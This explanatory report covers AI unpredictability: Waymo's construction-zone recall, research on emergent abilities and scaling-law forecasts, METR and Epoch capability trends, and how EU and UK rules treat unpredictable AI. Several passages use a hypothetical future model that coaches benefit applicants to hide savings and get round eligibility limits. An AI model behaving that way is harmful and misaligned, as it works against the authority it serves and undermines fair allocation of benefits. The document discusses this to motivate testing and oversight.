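The chance of no injury crash in any closure over the whole period would be about 83 per cent. The cars could be a hundred times more dangerous than usual in these scenes without visibly changing the total. Waymo's figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, so the comparison was not designed to show how its cars perform there. The DMV was reacting to cars entering work zones, which can put crews at risk long before a crash appears in the statistics.

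The dates in the recall report also suggest that these errors weren't independent. Five cars made a similar mistake on one day in April, and seven on one day in May. Human drivers who misread a closure may each have a different reason, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a scene that misleads one is likely to mislead others. Waymo doesn't state how many of its cars handled the same closures correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the report.

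Waymo doesn't say in its report whether it had tested similar closures before April, or how it tested the software update in June, so the report doesn't show that the cars had never encountered such scenes in testing. The later events show that a developer can know about a type of scene and change its software in response, and the software can still fail in scenes of that type. By November, Waymo knew that construction closures could cause problems, but each closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs, lights and traffic. One of Waymo's two explanations for the earlier failures, the wrong priority between hazards, also suggests a problem that might appear only when two familiar things occur together.

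The ban keeps driverless cars away from these scenes, so no one has to predict what they would do there. Before lifting it, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter writes. Millions more miles on city streets wouldn't provide that evidence. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000. Those closures would also have to vary as much as real ones do.

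## Abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow

A benefits office can test its AI assistant by rerunning it, rewording the questions and inventing unusual applicants, but these tests don't cover the larger model its supplier will train next year. If that model can coach applicants to get round the savings limit, the office won't know until the model exists, unless somebody forecasts this ability.

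Researchers have argued since 2022 about how far the abilities of larger models can be predicted. They can often predict how well a larger model will do on average, but individual abilities have been much harder to predict.

### Steady averages and sudden skills

Developers track training with a number called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls smoothly as developers add weights and data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for this, which in simpler letters is:

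```
loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b
```

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other constants from the results of smaller models. *E* is the loss that would remain however much *N* and *D* grew. If *a* were 0.3, ten times as many weights would halve the second term. A formula like this is called a scaling law, and developers can use it to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

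Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that specific abilities can change abruptly even as average performance improves predictably. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25 per cent, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30 per cent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

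A model's average loss is easier to predict than its performance on a particular task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of the average loss. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0.1 as the model learns to add. The average loss falls by less than two millionths, which is too little to see on a chart.

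Abilities can also go unnoticed in existing models because nobody has asked for them. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, ran on a version of GPT-3 with extra training for role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. More testing can uncover abilities like these, but it can't reveal what a model will be able to do before it has been trained.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term "emergent abilities", which it defines as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Its best example of a failed forecast is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or its training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion weights without the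 design change they had proposed, which showed that GPT-3's own developers had misjudged what a bigger model of the same general type could do.

Wei and colleagues didn't claim that each ability appears at a fixed model size. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion weights to start adding three-digit numbers, while GPT-3 needed 13 billion, and better training data could reduce the number needed further.

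### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten words and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance *p* of getting each word right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is *p*<sup>10</sup>. Three models of increasing size might do this:

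| Chance of getting each word right | Loss per word | Words right out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The first three columns show steady improvement. The last column seems to show an ability that the smallest model lacked and that then appeared quickly.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. On 100 questions, the smallest model in the table has a 91 per cent chance of getting none right, so a researcher would probably record its ability as zero. Multiple-choice scoring can also produce a jump, because a model's answer to a two-option question changes from wrong to right when the probability it gives the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

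Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance rose smoothly with size when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. When they accepted only fully correct answers but used many more questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also deliberately created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks. The networks' accuracy rose gradually with size, but they seemed to gain an ability suddenly when success required recognizing several images in a row correctly.

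Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That may be partly because these rules are common. But LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same tests with the Brier score, which has no sharp cut-off between right and wrong.

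The scoring rule explains only part of GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic. If a three-digit sum is right only when three independent digits are right, scores of 8 and 80 per cent correspond to about 43 and 93 per cent accuracy per digit, which is a smaller but still large improvement. The larger model also had 13 times as many weights, so the change may have been gradual across sizes in between that nobody tested.

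### A smooth curve is not yet a forecast

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious, and says that nothing in it should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had already tried a smoother measure in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. The models were making progress before their scores rose, but the researchers couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection to the mirage paper in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will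 show abrupt improvement, or when, so in Li's view the abilities are still unpredictable.

Even a forecaster who has the right curve needs to extend it very accurately. Suppose the forecaster expects the largest model in the table to get each word right 95 per cent of the time, and is off by two percentage points in either direction:

```
0.93^10 ≈ 0.48
0.95^10 ≈ 0.60
0.97^10 ≈ 0.74
```

A small error per word becomes a large error in the share of correct answers, and longer answers make it worse.

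The jump also matters to users, even if it comes from the scoring rule. Wei replied to the critics that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. If the benefits office needs letters with ten correct figures, a model that gets 11 per cent of letters entirely right is useless without a caseworker, while one that gets 60 per cent right starts to save time. The same applies to someone following instructions for making a weapon, because one wrong step may ruin the result.

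Schaeffer and colleagues are right that an abrupt jump in score is poor evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. A developer who already has a particular ability in mind can write test questions for it, measure the probability that small models assign to the right answers, and watch that probability rise long before any model succeeds. This doesn't work for an ability that nobody has thought of, because nobody can write test questions for it.

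### When the training seed decides

Some jumps remain even on smooth measures. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a reason for this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training many models with the same size and data that differed only in the training seed.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies of each model size, each from a different random seed. At many sizes, most copies either learned a method that worked on longer numbers or failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see the most common result.

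A single training run at each model size can be misleading. Suppose an ability appears in 10 per cent of runs at a small size, 40 per cent at a medium size and 90 per cent at a large size. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 49 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) of seeing failure, failure and then success. The ability would then seem to require a large model, even though one in ten small models has it.

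The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure based on the loss. They also trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested each copy on new sentences to see which rule it had learned. Most of the six-layer copies scored 100 per cent, and some scored zero. As in the example of the carer with £40,000 in savings, the data allowed two rules, and chance in training determined which one each copy learned.

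Their evidence from larger language models is weaker. Training these from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They reset part of its final layers to random values and trained it further on news articles and exam questions. With 10 per cent exam questions in the mix, some copies scored near zero on MMLU, while others scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The difference was mostly whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format. A version with three times as many weights learned the format every time.

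*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. The study used Pythia, a family of research models with copies saved throughout training and ten training runs for each size, each with a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies.

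The sudden improvement coincided with a change in attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. To continue a repeated sequence, the model has to find where the current number appeared before and copy what came next. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from just after the improvement and inserted them into the version of the model saved just before it. With 16 of these patterns, the earlier version recovered most of the later one's performance. This is good evidence about the cause, but the method can't forecast the patterns because the researchers needed the later version to find them.

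*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes during training on several continuous measures at once. Together, these studies suggest that scoring doesn't explain every jump. But they mostly concern very small models and simple skills. Nobody knows how much the seed affects the abilities of the largest systems, because companies can't afford to train them dozens of times.

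The benefits office can't remove this kind of chance by fixing the random numbers used to choose the words of an answer, because training has already settled the weights. Before training, its supplier could honestly give at most a probability that the new model will have some ability. If one small model lacks a dangerous ability, that is weak evidence that other models of its size would lack it.

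### From average loss to a particular task

Developers can predict a model's loss, so they would like to use it to predict task scores. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports evidence that a model's loss is a better guide to its abilities than its size is. Models of different sizes that reach the same loss on the same data tend to have similar abilities. But developers can't use this comparison to predict the abilities of a model whose loss is lower than any earlier model's.

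Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested how often a simple curve links a model's loss to its score on a task. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. Only some of these patterns are emergence in the usual sense, so the result doesn't mean that 61 per cent of abilities appear suddenly.

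The patterns also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one research group's models and followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. A forecaster relying on the clean curve would not have known that it held only for that setup. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which tries to replace simple curves with a trained forecasting model, describes reliable prediction of task scores as an unsolved problem.

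Even forecasting the loss requires care. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that the two most influential studies of scaling gave contradictory advice. The 2020 study recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of data, and developers who followed it trained their models on too little text. The 2022 study recommended increasing both at the same rate.

Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty in predicting performance to poorly chosen training settings, such as how much the weights change at each step. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models of up to 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. They could see no law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but one appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. They still warn that small errors compound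 when researchers extend the curve further.

### What people mean by "emergence"

Part of the dispute is about what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argue against a stronger claim, that the change is both sharp and unpredictable. Sharpness and unpredictability don't always go together. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, and an ability can grow slowly for years and still surprise people who never measured it.

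Philosophers often mean something else again. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that abilities belong to the network as a whole and that nobody can derive them from the simple arithmetic of its parts. On this view, arguments about scoring rules miss the point. Havlík may be right about the nature of these systems, but this says little about forecasting them. He compares neural networks to the weather, and meteorologists forecast the weather quite well for a few days without deriving it from individual molecules. (The word has yet another meaning in "emergent misalignment".)

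For people who have to prepare for a new model, it is useful to know whether anyone could have forecast the ability, and from what evidence. A jump that a developer predicted is less of a problem than a gradual change that nobody was monitoring.

### The trends of 2026

The best-known forecast of AI progress is based on task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which is how long people take on such tasks, not how long the model runs.

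METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In early 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put its growth at about tenfold a year and included a forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet come. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

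This makes it possible to check the original trend as a forecast:

```
forecast for November 2026:  1 hour × 2^(20 months / 7 months) ≈ 7 hours
METR's later figure:         up to 27 hours
```

The forecast correctly predicted growth but was too low by a factor of almost four, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. The next forecast has the same uncertainty about pace. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give about 270 hours after a year, and one of seven months would give about 90.

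The measured time horizons are less certain than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope as well.

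A forecast for tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to other work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Different definitions of a task may explain some of the gap, but it is far too large for the benchmark horizon to serve as a forecast of ordinary office work.

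The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. At the earlier pace, a five-point rise would take a little over four months.

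Progress at a single company can depart further from its past trend. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up in capabilities overall. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Someone inside the company may therefore be able to forecast its next model better than a regulator can.

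Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no such scale has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that a rise from 160 to 165 on an index is the same improvement as a rise from 169 to 174. This is a good reason not to read a straight line as proof that AI itself is improving at a steady rate. Forecasting next year's index score still makes sense, as long as people remember that they are forecasting only the score.

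Scores on a single benchmark can change much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in a later post. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

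A score under 1 per cent gives a forecaster very little to work with. Imagine a test on which the odds of success multiply by 2.3 every month, and two models that both score "under 1 per cent" at the start:

```
start at 0.9%:    odds 0.0091 × 2.3^8 ≈ 7.1     after eight months: 88%
start at 0.01%:   odds 0.0001 × 2.3^8 ≈ 0.08    after eight months: 7%
```

On a 100-question test, both models would probably score zero or close to it at first. The forecaster would also have to know the monthly rate, and couldn't infer it from a row of zeros. The final score depends on the setup too, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points higher with the adapted setup.

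### What has been forecastable

The record so far suggests that forecasts do better with broad averages than with particular abilities, and that even the averages need regular correction:

| Quantity | Range of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of a larger model | Up to 8 times the largest model in the fit | Accurate with 256 combinations of settings per size, no visible law with 16 |
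| Score on a particular task, from the loss | Across the models in one earlier study | Smooth and predictable for 18 tasks out of 46 |
| METR's time horizon, from the seven-month trend | 20 months | Too low by a factor of almost 4 |
| Pace of METR's time horizon, from the estimate of early 2026 | Most of a year | Still about ten times a year |
| Score on ARC-AGI-3, from the first results | 8 months | Scores under 1 per cent gave no usable forecast of 70 to 100 per cent |

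The test in the second row is easier than forecasting a score that nobody has seen, because it checks whether a curve fits results that researchers already had.

A supplier could therefore tell the benefits office roughly how much better next year's model will be at predicting text and perhaps, within a factor of several, the length of software task it will be able to complete. The office couldn't tell from either figure whether the model will coach applicants to hide their savings. To find out, the office or its supplier has to think of the possibility, write test cases, and run them on smaller models now and on the new model before it replaces the old assistant.

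## How European Union and British rules describe unpredictable AI

The European Union will legally require some of this testing from December 2027. If a public authority uses an AI system to decide who qualifies for benefits, the system will normally count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and testing will have to ensure that it performs "consistently". The Act does not define that word, which could mean that the cleaner gets the same answer twice, that she and her neighbour get the same answer, or that the error rate is the same this year as last year.

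European and British officials have been writing about unpredictable AI since at least 2020, mostly without saying what makes it unpredictable. Their wording matters because providers have to turn it into tests, and each of the five kinds of unpredictability needs a different test.

### The European Commission's first plan

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for a future AI law. It lists opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour as features of many AI technologies that could make existing law hard to enforce. The Commission describes opacity as the "black box" effect but does not explain what it means by unpredictability.

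The next sentence is about officials and affected people who can't check how an AI system contributed to a decision. That problem arises after the decision, from opacity and poor records. If the benefits office keeps the prompt, the weights and the random numbers, and controls the rounding, a tribunal can reproduce an answer that nobody could have predicted. So this example doesn't show which kind of unpredictability the Commission meant, if it meant a particular kind at all.

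The Commission is more specific in other passages. It describes systems that keep learning while in use, with effects that nobody could have anticipated at the design stage. It also warns that software updates can create risks that a product didn't have when it went on sale. An update can bring a new ability, so this warning can cover capability emergence. Both passages are about systems that change, but random draws, rounding, rewording and unfamiliar cases can cause surprises even when the system stays the same.

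The remedies the Commission was considering fit the five kinds of unpredictability better than its description of the problem does. Training data that "cover all relevant scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations" would reduce out-of-distribution behaviour. A rule that outcomes must be "reproducible" would affect sampling variation and numerical nondeterminism. The Commission also suggested that only a human might be allowed to reject an application for social security benefits. That could protect the cleaner from a wrong answer, whatever its cause, as long as the caseworker noticed the error. None of the remedies concerns unexpected abilities in larger models, which is unsurprising because the paper came out three months before GPT-3.

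### Adaptivity and autonomy in Britain

In March 2023 the UK government, then led by Rishi Sunak, published its own white paper, which was a policy proposal, not a law. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, at first without a legal duty to do so, and identified AI by two characteristics, "adaptivity" and "autonomy".

In the white paper's account of adaptivity, developers train AI systems "once or continually", and the systems find patterns that people often can't see, which is a form of opacity. Through training, the systems also often become able to perform "new forms of inference not directly envisioned by their human programmers". That could describe capability emergence, and the white paper notes elsewhere that large language models had developed "beyond expectations". It could also describe out-of-distribution behaviour, since a model that applies a learned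 rule to a new kind of case is making an inference its programmers may not have envisioned.

Autonomy means that some systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. The government worried mainly about who would be responsible for those decisions. It concluded that adaptivity and autonomy together can make a system's outputs difficult to "explain, predict, or control". These are separate difficulties. For example, a caseworker who reads every draft letter controls what the office sends, even if she can't predict or explain the drafts.

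Neither adaptivity nor autonomy covers differences in output caused by random sampling, rounding or the wording of a prompt. If the cleaner gets two different answers because the decoder drew different random numbers, the model hasn't adapted or become more autonomous.

The EU's AI Act uses the similar word "adaptiveness" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to keep learning after release. The British white paper counts image generators as adaptive because they learned from large amounts of online content, but a generator whose weights stay fixed after release is not adaptive in the EU's sense. A company could therefore truthfully describe such a generator as adaptive to a British regulator but not to an EU one.

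### Different results for the same inputs

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text with the changes marked. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

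The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each part of this definition. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines treat autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement, which has little to do with randomness. For example, an assistant that sends letters by itself with the random draw turned off is autonomous, even though its answers may be perfectly repeatable. An assistant that drafts letters at a high temperature for a caseworker to approve is less autonomous, but its output varies more.

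Paragraph 22 follows one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) in describing adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while in use. It adds that the system may then produce "different results" from the same inputs.

This is true. If the benefits assistant learned from the morning's conversations, its weights would change, and the cleaner might get a different answer after lunch. But it would be easy to turn the sentence around and treat different answers as a sign of learning. A model with fixed weights and no random draw can also give different answers to identical requests, as Thinking Machines Lab found. Paragraph 22 doesn't mention rounding, or the random draw that most chatbots use. An office that wanted to know why two answers differed would have to check several possible causes:

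| Possible cause | What changed | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | The weights | Compare a hash of the weights from before and after |
| Sampling variation | The random numbers | Rerun with the same seed and the rounding controlled |
| Numerical nondeterminism | The order of addition | Rerun on software that keeps the order fixed |
| New background material | Text the office's software adds to the message | Compare the full logged prompts |

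The last cause is hard to classify. An assistant that saves notes on earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts will behave differently with use, although its weights stay the same. The guidelines refer to a system's ability to "automatically learn" but don't discuss stored notes, so it isn't clear whether such an assistant counts as adaptive.

Confusing these causes would not change which systems the Act covers. Paragraph 23 explains that the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, and the guidelines call inference the indispensable condition. Unpredictability isn't a condition either. Nobody can guess a hash function's output, but it falls outside the definition because people wrote all its rules.

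Mistaking varied answers for continued learning could matter once a system is in use, because the EU's AI Act has extra rules for systems that continue to learn. A regulator who made this mistake might ask the supplier about those rules when the temperature setting had caused the variation. A regulator might also wrongly take a supplier's truthful statement that its model doesn't learn in use as a promise of stable answers.

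The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, separates the two ideas in one technical list. Authorities use the list's classification of AI systems to decide which bodies are competent to assess them. Machine-learning systems "that learn from their environment" have one code, and generative AI systems have another.

### What providers have to foresee

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Since the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, providers don't have to foresee individual answers. A supplier can foresee that the assistant will wrongly turn some carers away, and estimate how many, even though it can't predict which answer the cleaner will read this afternoon.

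On this reading, sampling variation and prompt sensitivity are both foreseeable risks. Any supplier knows that applicants will describe the same situation in different ways, even if it doesn't know which wording will cause an error. Unfamiliar cases are harder to foresee. A careful supplier could think of a carer with £40,000 in savings, but nobody can list every unusual applicant. The Act allows for this by requiring providers to look for further risks in data from actual use. Once they find one, it becomes a known risk that they have to address.

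Providers must also test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This wording suits sampling variation, because a provider can limit the share of wrong answers without promising that every answer will be right. But the choice of metric can hide consistent errors about one group. An assistant that is always wrong about carers could meet a threshold of 90 per cent accuracy on a single run, as could one that is sometimes wrong about everyone.

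Articles 10 and 13 are more relevant to out-of-distribution behaviour. Article 10 requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. This is less demanding in one respect than the 2020 idea of covering all relevant scenarios. If only one applicant in 5,000 is a carer with high savings, a representative sample of 1,000 files will probably contain none, while a set that covered all relevant scenarios would need at least one. But Article 10 also requires providers to identify data gaps that would prevent compliance.

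Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions that give the expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. An office would need separate figures for employees and self-employed people, not just an average, to work out how far the system's accuracy would fall if the mix of applicants changed.

### "Unexpected performance" and "consistently"

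Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". In ordinary English, "unexpected performance" could cover all five kinds of unpredictability, but the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A new version of the assistant might start coaching applicants to hide their savings and still answer questions about eligibility as well as expected. Its overseers would then have to treat the coaching as an anomaly rather than as unexpected performance.

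The problems they can detect also depend on which answers they read. A caseworker who reads one answer to the cleaner can't tell whether a second run would have been different. She might notice prompt sensitivity if she also read the neighbour's answer. To find either problem reliably, the office would have to send repeated and reworded test messages, which the article doesn't mention. The article does require a stop button or similar procedure, which is useful whatever the cause, provided somebody notices the problem in time.

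Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". "In those respects" suggests a stable level of accuracy over time. On that reading, an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time every month would comply, even if its errors fell on different people each time the same cases were rerun. Article 9 more loosely requires that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", which a court could more easily read as requiring the same answer to the same case.

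Neither article requires identical output. The Commission's 2020 suggestion that outcomes be reproducible does not appear in Articles 9 to 15. Article 12 requires systems to be able to log events, but it doesn't list the seed, the batch or the other details needed for an exact rerun.

Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. This is the Act's broadest phrase on the subject. An inconsistency within the system could be a random draw or a rounding difference, one from interaction with people could be a difference in wording, and the environment can present unfamiliar conditions. The article suggests backup systems as a remedy, which would help if a server failed. A second copy of the same model would help little with an unfamiliar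 case, because it would probably make the same mistake.

### New abilities in general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models come closest to describing capability emergence. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies a model with such capabilities as having systemic risk, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

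These rules cover models according to how capable they are, not whether they surprised anyone. A model that matched the leading models exactly when forecasters expected would still be covered. The half-billion-weight model in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment would fall far short of the standard, even though emergent misalignment had surprised experts. The standard also rises as the leading models improve.

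The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. Nobody can foresee the effects of an ability that nobody has thought of, but once testers find it, its effects may become foreseeable before it does any harm. The definition can therefore cover abilities that nobody forecast before training, provided somebody looks for them afterwards.

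The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. When a supplier replaces the model inside the benefits assistant, the change counts as a substantial modification if it was unplanned and affects whether the assistant meets the Act's requirements. The provider then needs a new assessment whether or not it expected the new model's abilities.

### Dates, and a new use of "reproducible"

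The 2026 amendments postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the delay gives businesses more time to understand and apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still in development. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system, and the original bans | 2 February 2025 |
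| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| New ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as benefits, hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

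A benefits office in the EU could therefore have until August 2030 to comply if it starts using an assistant before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the assistant's design.

The new ban covers systems whose purpose is to make such material. It also covers other systems if producing the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. "Reproducible" can't sensibly mean that the system produces the identical image again, because a provider could then avoid the ban just by leaving random sampling on.

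It more plausibly means that people can get the same kind of result repeatedly. Suppose a request succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts. The chance of at least one success is 64 per cent after 20 attempts and 95 per cent after 60. The outcome is easy to obtain even though no single attempt is predictable. A recital supports this reading, since it treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. It doesn't set a rate, so providers still have to judge how low the likelihood must be.

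### Liability for unexpected behaviour

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products, explicitly including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must put the directive into force through national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Injured people will sue under those national laws, so they could have to wait for the new rules if their country misses the deadline.

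Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable without being at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. According to a recital in the text from the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable when that behaviour harms someone.

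The recital appears to be mainly about learning, because the sentences before it are about products that learn or gain features after release. A driverless car with fixed software that misreads an unfamiliar construction zone hasn't developed new behaviour, but a person it injures wouldn't need the recital, because the general test of expected safety applies to fixed products too. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, chiefly death, injury, and damage to property or private data, so the cleaner can't claim under it if the assistant's mistake only costs her a benefit payment.

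The cause of the behaviour matters more for proof. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every million replies to the same question. The injured person could repeat the question many times and see only harmless answers. If the advice was instead caused by the question's wording or an unfamiliar case, the same question might produce it every time.

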